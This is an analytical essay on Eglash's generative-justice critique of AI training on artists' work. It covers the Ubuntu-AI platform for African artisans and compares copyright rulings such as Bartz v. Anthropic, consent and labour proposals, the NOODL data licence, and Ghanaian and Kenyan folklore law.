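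Moats and Ganguly describe a more ambitious project than the team's own report does. They say the team developed a custom image generator with a "novel architecture", which would train on the artists' work with their consent and make every output traceable to particular artists. The team's report describes a platform for displaying and licensing work, and proposes existing style-transfer methods. Moats and Ganguly interviewed Eglash, so they may have had later plans in mind. They have better support for their observation that only the Ubuntu-AI team tried to work out how an affected community could have some ownership of what a model produces.

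The team gives no figure for licence income in either version of its report or in the 2024 paper, and the university's article gives none. None of these accounts records a payment for the archive from an AI company, including OpenAI, which had funded its creation. In the 2024 paper, the team says only that the platform "slowly grows", and no figures on its present use have been published. The Center for Generative Justice lists a 2025 chapter by Eglash, Bennett, Robinson and Nayebare, *Ubuntu AI: Machine Learning for Regenerative Design Ecologies*, that may give a fuller account.

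The 400 registrations show that artists in seven countries were willing to share their work with an AI project that offered them money and some control. This supports the claim that many creators want to be included on fair terms. The $40,000 is much weaker evidence, because it came from one company's research budget and a university team decided how to share it out. By Eglash's definition, this looks like distributive justice. The team says the money was only meant to get the system started, but the published figures don't cover any later payments.

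A better test would run after the grant ended and record how many licences outside customers bought, what each artist earned and how much the platform cost to run. Running costs matter because "all net profit" may be zero, and a platform that pays artists only while a university or a company subsidises it has not created a self-sustaining cycle.

The artists got something besides money. The team built a prototype "upcycling" tool that takes an artisan's picture of leftover material and returns an idea for a product. In one set of examples, it turned the same fabric scraps into designs for three bags, one hexagonal, one shaped like a geodesic dome and one shaped like a flower. Artists on the platform tried the prototype, though there is no report of anyone sewing or selling one of the bags. The team has also made the platform's code open source while keeping the artists' data closed. Other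 communities can therefore copy the system without taking the artists' work, and someone has already asked for an African American version.

### Who runs the platform?

Eglash's principle requires that artists control production as well as benefit from it. In 2023 contributors could do little more than comment on one another's work. The team planned to add forums and then deliberation software, so that ownership and governance could pass fully to the contributors. The later web version still describes this as a future step. In the 2024 paper, Eglash and colleagues call the initial design temporary scaffolding that users' ideas gradually change, and report that they are asking artists how they would like AI to be used. Such consultation can improve a platform, but the researchers still make the final decision.

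Robinson and colleagues, who include Eglash and Nayebare, later set a stricter standard, which they call the prefigurative principle. It requires a project to build equity into its development instead of treating it as a future goal. A promise to eventually hand over control does not meet this standard.

There may be good reasons for the delay. A platform with little income gives its members little to govern, and an early handover might leave them mainly with the hosting bills. Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that shared control is hard even in small communities, which need ways to monitor whether people follow the rules and to change those rules democratically. But the team could have started with smaller decisions, such as how to divide the $40,000. It has not explained who would vote after a handover, whether NGOs would vote on behalf of their members, or whether a majority could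 license the archive to a company that some artists distrust.

### Designed in Africa, made in Detroit

The team found licensing pictures of the baskets more attractive than selling the baskets themselves. Eglash argues that shipping products overseas has a huge carbon footprint and that the costs take much of the profit. He gives no figures, and the emissions depend heavily on whether a parcel goes by air or by sea. He proposes that African artists design products for small workshops in Detroit to make.

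With a further grant from the university, the team planned to bring together six undergraduates, six Detroit artisans who know 3D printing and laser cutting, and artists from the platform. They would use style transfer to turn licensed African designs into new products and use AI to research which ones might sell. They would make the products in Detroit and market them through Artisanal Futures, the team's existing platform for local businesses. The African artists would receive credit and payment.

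This could generate licence income, since the Detroit workshops would be using the designs in products they sell. It would suit a textile designer in Lagos well. The basket maker might do worse, because most of her work is in the weaving, and a laser cutter in Detroit would do the making. She would receive a fee for a pattern instead of the price of a basket. By the theory's own standards, it matters whether she still gets to practise her craft, so the team would need to show that licences add to artists' sales rather than replace them.

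### Ubuntu as a label

The platform's name implies more than fair payment, since ubuntu is the idea that a person exists through relations with others. In Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Anye Nyamnjoh argues that writers on AI ethics often describe a problem such as bias or data colonialism and introduce ubuntu as a source of care and solidarity, but don't explain how it would lead to different institutions or decisions. Nyamnjoh proposes asking whether ubuntu brings new forms of reasoning, obligation or governance, or only signals cultural difference.

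The Ubuntu-AI project did build a platform, and parts of its design reflect the idea. Artists join through associations, and a teacher can hire a weaver to talk to a class instead of just showing the students a picture of kente cloth. The licences are more conventional. A buyer asks one artist for permission and pays that artist, much as in a picture library. Nyamnjoh describes relational approaches as challenging this model, because the use of data affects people beyond the individual who consents. On the platform, that would mean giving other weavers some say over the use of a pattern they share.

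Working through associations does not guarantee fairness either. Afrika Techno Policy's essay cites Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who warn that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can perpetuate the exclusion of women. Kente weaving in Ghana was traditionally reserved for men, so a weavers' guild that decides who counts as authentic could keep women off the platform. The team mentions groups that work with women crafters, which may help, but it doesn't describe any way to appeal an association's decision.

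On the published evidence, ubuntu is still mostly a label for the platform's finances, since the lottery and individual licences would work the same way under another name. The idea could make the most difference at the planned handover, because contributors would then have to decide together what they owe one another, including whether artists whose work sells should share the income with those whose work doesn't.

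## How the critique compares with those based on copyright, consent and labour

Eglash and his co-authors doubt that copyright can protect artists from AI companies. But artists on Ubuntu-AI can sell licences only to people who want to pay or have to, and copyright is the main reason anyone would have to. Other critics rely more on copyright, or base their arguments on consent, labour or community control, and they disagree about who should receive what.

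| Basis of the critique | What AI companies do wrong | Who has a claim | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copy protected works without a licence | The copyright owner, often a publisher or record label | Damages or a licence fee |
| Consent | Use work without its maker's agreement | Each person whose work they use | A right to opt in or opt out |
| Labour | Profit from artists' work without paying for it | Artists, as workers | Collective bargaining, minimum pay or a basic income |
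| Community control | Use a shared language or tradition without asking its holders | The community | Agreement in advance and a share of the benefits |
| Generative justice | Take value and return too little to its source | Everyone who generates the value | Control by those who generate it, and a direct share in its benefits |

### Copyright and the assumption of harmless copying

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the two that matter most here are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. They have often allowed non-expressive use, which Hansen (2024) describes in *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* as copying that does not pass on a work's expression for people to read or enjoy. Google, for example, scanned more than 20 million books so that users could search them, but a reader who found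 a useful snippet still had to get the book to read the rest.

Training an image generator resembles non-expressive copying, because the model learns from pictures without displaying them. Eglash and colleagues respond with an argument from David Opderbeck's *Copyright in AI Training Data* (2024), that judges allowed such copying because they assumed it would not hurt the artist's sales. An image generator can hurt those sales even when no output copies a particular picture.

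This explains well why the older cases may be a poor guide, but copyright does not cover style, and most of the competing pictures copy nothing that it does cover. Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, reports the legal scholar Edward Lee's objection that counting such competition as harm would in effect give authors exclusive rights over styles and genres. Bruni replies that training begins with exact copies of whole works, whereas a painter who absorbs someone's style makes none.

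In June 2025 two judges of the same federal court in California ruled that training AI models on the books in their cases was fair use. They disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated works should count as harm to authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to a worry that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a model can produce countless works in a fraction of the time. He thought authors might win a future case by proving market dilution, in which large numbers of AI works reduce sales of the originals. He wrote that this probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

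Chhabria's view is close to Opderbeck's, and he ruled against the authors because they had too little evidence of harm. The newer sales figures for self-published novels are the kind of evidence he wanted. Bruni also describes an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon in which trained writers and an AI model imitated well-known authors. When the model worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained it further on all of an author's books, experts and ordinary readers both preferred the AI versions. So training on an author's books can make a model a stronger competitor to that author, though a single picture in a scraped collection of billions probably has far less effect.

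In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI developer that had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. Bruni notes that the court held this was not fair use, particularly because the tool could replace Westlaw and threatened its market position. The ruling fits Opderbeck's argument, but it doesn't give illustrators a clear precedent because the tool was not a generative model.

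### Rich companies and small competitors

Eglash and colleagues have practical doubts about copyright because AI companies can afford to buy whole image archives, and because strict rules may only keep small companies from competing with them.

Events have supported the point about money, and in one respect creators are worse off than feared. Under Alsup's ruling, a company needs a lawfully bought copy of a book but no licence. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books, often second-hand copies, whose resale earns authors nothing. Meta had explored licensing, with reported budgets of up to $100 million. According to Bruni, it gave up after finding that publishers often lacked the necessary rights and that most of the same books were already on LibGen, a pirate library.

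The evidence on small competitors is more mixed. Lee argues that Alsup's approach favours rich companies over startups and university researchers, who can't buy and scan millions of books. ROSS was a startup, and it closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit. But it had copied a competitor's product, and a rule against such copying protects small publishers as well as large ones. The concern about small competitors is mainly a reason not to charge everyone the same price. It also applies to Ubuntu-AI, because a startup in Kampala might be unable to afford the whole archive unless the artists charged it less than they charged OpenAI.

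Bruni proposes a "value-extraction" theory similar to Eglash's. She argues that income from successful works normally helps finance new ones. With generative AI, a model takes value from existing works and its developer keeps the proceeds. Purely AI-generated output has no copyright, so no one can recover the value that way. She thinks this could reduce the supply of new works even if AI output takes no customers from existing ones.

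The same objection applies to that last step as to Eglash's theory, since authors who sell as many books as before still have the income and the reason to write. Bruni herself adds that publishers and platforms often keep the benefits of copyright, so stronger protection might do little for most authors.

### Who could claim from the Anthropic settlement?

Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, which Alsup did not accept as fair use. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, the largest copyright recovery ever. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several objectors have since appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

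The payments compensate authors for piracy and do not set a price for training. A company that buys the books it trains on avoids this liability. The authors who were paid gained no say over future models.

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its owner had to have registered it with the United States Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Of roughly seven million pirated works, fewer than 500,000 qualified, according to Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* Foreign owners could claim, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that they are less likely to have registered, since basic copyright protection doesn't require it.

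An African novelist with an American publisher might therefore have received a payment. Baskets and cloth have no ISBN, so a weaver could have claimed only as the owner of rights in a registered book. If an American press had published a book of photographs of kente and registered it in time, the settlement would have paid the press and perhaps the photographer, but not the weavers. This is not a fault in a settlement about pirated books, but it shows how little copyright may do for the people Eglash and his co-authors are most concerned about.

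### When is permission enough?

Critiques based on consent hold that a company should not use someone's work unless she agrees, which is a simpler standard than market harm. An opt-in scheme requires the company to ask her first, while an opt-out scheme lets it use the work until she objects. The European Union has chosen a form of opt-out, in which commercial developers may copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved her rights in a way that software can read.

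Opting out leaves most of the effort to the artist, who has to know about the scheme and find the copies of her pictures on other people's websites. She may also be too late, because deleting a picture from a dataset does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Ubuntu-AI asks artists to opt in, so Eglash and his co-authors evidently agree that companies should get permission.

The AI double bind is why Eglash and his co-authors don't think permission is enough. When an artist expects to become invisible if she refuses, her agreement shows only that she preferred the offer to invisibility, not that the company divided the gains fairly. Similarly, someone who accepts low pay from the only employer in town has consented to the job, and may even be better off for it, but the employer may still be exploiting her.

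The argument is weakest in its claim that refusal makes an individual artist invisible. Parker and Goldenfein (2025), in *Labor not property*, describe a more ordinary pressure that doesn't depend on that claim. A musician needs a label or a platform to reach listeners. If its contract allows AI training, she may have to accept that or lose the whole deal. A right to opt out is then worth little to her unless musicians can bargain together or the law forbids making the deal conditional on training.

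### A wage instead of a licence

Parker and Goldenfein, of Melbourne Law School, think artists who campaign for copyright are campaigning for the wrong thing. They discuss Suno and Udio, whose models generate songs. The three major record labels, which together control around 70 percent of the global music market, sued both companies in 2024 for copying recordings to train the models.

A model trained on millions of recordings learns what the drums usually do in a country song, or how a pop song usually develops. Parker and Goldenfein argue that if labels can charge for this learning, they will in effect own styles that whole communities developed. Copyright once let white musicians exploit gospel and the blues freely, and labels could now treat the same traditions as their property.

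This overstates what a licence for training would do. A label doesn't need to own the blues to object to someone copying its recordings, and anyone could still write a blues song. But Parker and Goldenfein are right that the fees would go to the owners of recordings and not to the communities behind the genre. It is also hard to see how to divide the fees fairly. If each artist's share depended on streams, the ten most-streamed artists in the world would get around 36 percent. If it depended on the number of recordings, a band with a small catalogue, such as Joy Division, would earn less than its prolific imitators.

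Parker and Goldenfein would rather treat art as labour. They support an American bill under which streaming platforms would pay musicians a new royalty directly, bypassing their contracts with labels. They also point to public income schemes for artists in France, Ireland and Norway. They propose a basic income for artists that AI companies would partly fund and a public commission or another collectively governed body would manage. Nobody would have to trace an output back to a particular work, which is an advantage over licensing.

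In Eglash's terms this is distributive justice, which is also what Parker and Goldenfein say they want. A basic income alone would let the company train its models as it chose and pay afterwards. Eglash and colleagues prefer workers and communities to own the AI they use. They cite research that found that worker-owned platform cooperatives had less extractive working practices and created new opportunities for vulnerable gig workers. They do not expect the same from corporations that adopt "flat" management, because these firms often oppose unions and make jobs less secure.

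The two sides share some ground. Parker and Goldenfein also want to turn generative AI platforms into public utilities, like water or libraries, which would change who controls them. Eglash and colleagues want government help for worker-owned firms, such as the advantage Los Angeles County gives them when they bid for public contracts.

A basic income could even advance generative justice, because an artist with a secure income can turn down a bad contract or give time to a cooperative. A share in a cooperative earns her nothing until the cooperative has customers, and the Ubuntu-AI team has reported no licence income from outside. Redistribution therefore looks like the faster way to support artists, but ownership would protect them better if a government later cut the payments.

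African artists may have less to gain from the labour approach. France and Norway can pay artists from taxes, but Uganda has far less to spend and little power to tax OpenAI. An American scheme would presumably pay American artists, even if the models had also learned from Ugandan artists' work. Parker and Goldenfein do not propose an international fund. The approach also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where self-employed artists who jointly agree on prices risk breaking competition law.

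### The NOODL licence

Some African researchers have tried to make licensing fairer, in work that grew partly out of a copyright dispute. Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, wanted to build translation tools from JW300, a collection of texts that Jehovah's Witnesses had published in many languages. *The NOODL license*, a talk by the Kenyan intellectual property expert Melissa Omino published by the Centre on Knowledge Governance, describes the dispute. The dispute supports the doubt about strict copyright, since the people who needed freer access were African developers with few alternatives.

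Omino and Chijioke Okorie led the design of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, for datasets that Africans create themselves. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains the problem they saw with ordinary open licences, which give a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same terms. The company has the computers and staff to release a product and take over the local market before local developers have built anything.

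NOODL lets anyone use and adapt a dataset if they credit its creators and share adaptations on the same terms. Before they start, users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider. This could be money, access to computers, training or a part in developing the product. Users elsewhere don't have to do this, so the licence puts less of a burden on a small African company than on Google.

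By April 2026 only one dataset used the NOODL licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people speak. Lilian Wanzare led the work at Maseno University in Kenya. People who had helped to create the dataset took part in workshops, designed the rules for sharing it and decided to adopt NOODL. That gave them more control than artists have so far had over Ubuntu-AI.

It is less clear what communities will get in return. Tarkowski finds the rules on benefits underdeveloped and questions whether communities could enforce them. Chinese AI companies owed nothing, because the World Bank did not class China as high-income. The South African lab Lelapa AI has written a variant, the Esethu licence, that distinguishes between users in Africa and users elsewhere.

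The California rulings create a further problem for both the licence and Ubuntu-AI, because a copyright licence can impose conditions only on copying that needs permission. If training is fair use, an American company that obtained the recordings lawfully could say it didn't need the licence. A provider can make users accept a contract before they download the data, but the contract wouldn't bind a company that got its copy from someone else.

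### Who may speak for a community?

Omino distinguishes the communities that keep a language alive from those that create datasets in it, according to Digital Watch's account of a panel discussion, *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025). The people who chose NOODL had created a dataset. They had a good claim to decide how their own recordings were used, but they could not have granted a company exclusive use of Dholuo on behalf of its five million speakers.

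On the same panel, Deshni Govender, a South African specialist in law and technology, pointed out that extraction also happens within African countries, in the name of open collaboration. A university or an NGO could collect a benefit on a community's behalf and pass little of it on, so keeping the money in Africa is not enough to satisfy Eglash's principle.

African officials, academics, AI developers and creators discussed these problems in February 2026 at the Cradle of Humankind in South Africa. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Knowledge Governance and Just AI* (2026) records their proposals without endorsing any. Some participants wanted AI developers to disclose the traditional knowledge they use, obtain the community's free and informed consent beforehand, and share the benefits. They also discussed varying copyright by type of use, so that creators would have the strongest rights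 where AI outputs replace their work in the market, while non-profit research would generally be free. This approach returns to the question of market harm that Opderbeck raised, and it would spare many small developers.

The list of participants shows how hard representation is. Eight of the 18 people named were government officials, copyright officials or diplomats. They attended in a personal capacity. None of the institutions listed beside participants' names is an artisans' association or an Indigenous community's own organisation, though the proposals call for Indigenous peoples and local communities to take part in making policy.

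### Designs with no single author

NOODL's promoters offer a form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, that records each dataset contributor's role and percentage. No form could do this for kente, because weavers have developed it over generations. Copyright usually expires some decades after an author's death, so it leaves old patterns free for anyone to use, including AI companies. A weaver may own the copyright in a new cloth but not in the traditional pattern behind it.

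Ghana's Copyright Act of 2005 addresses this by counting kente and adinkra designs by unknown authors as folklore and giving the rights to the President in trust for the people. Commercial users must apply to a national board and pay a fee. This stops one weaver from selling the whole tradition, but it is close to what Eglash means by distributive justice, since a central body collects the value. The law also gives no rights to Ewe weavers across the border in Togo, who make kente too.

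A 2016 Kenyan law instead lets communities authorise or refuse the use of their cultural expressions. That fits generative justice better, though someone still has to decide who belongs to a community and what happens when two communities share a design and disagree. Eglash and colleagues suggest that communities govern their own AI locally and agree globally on broad principles such as human rights, but they do not say how to settle disputes over shared designs.

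One possible arrangement would let a weaver keep the fee for a picture of a particular cloth, while a cooperative collected a separate fee whenever a company trained a model on many weavers' versions of the pattern. The cooperative would need open membership and a way for outsiders to challenge its decisions. Some designs, such as a motif that its holders regard as sacred, might have to stay out of training data at any price. Eglash's principle allows for such a refusal because it gives producers control, although most of his own examples concern value that people want to circulate.
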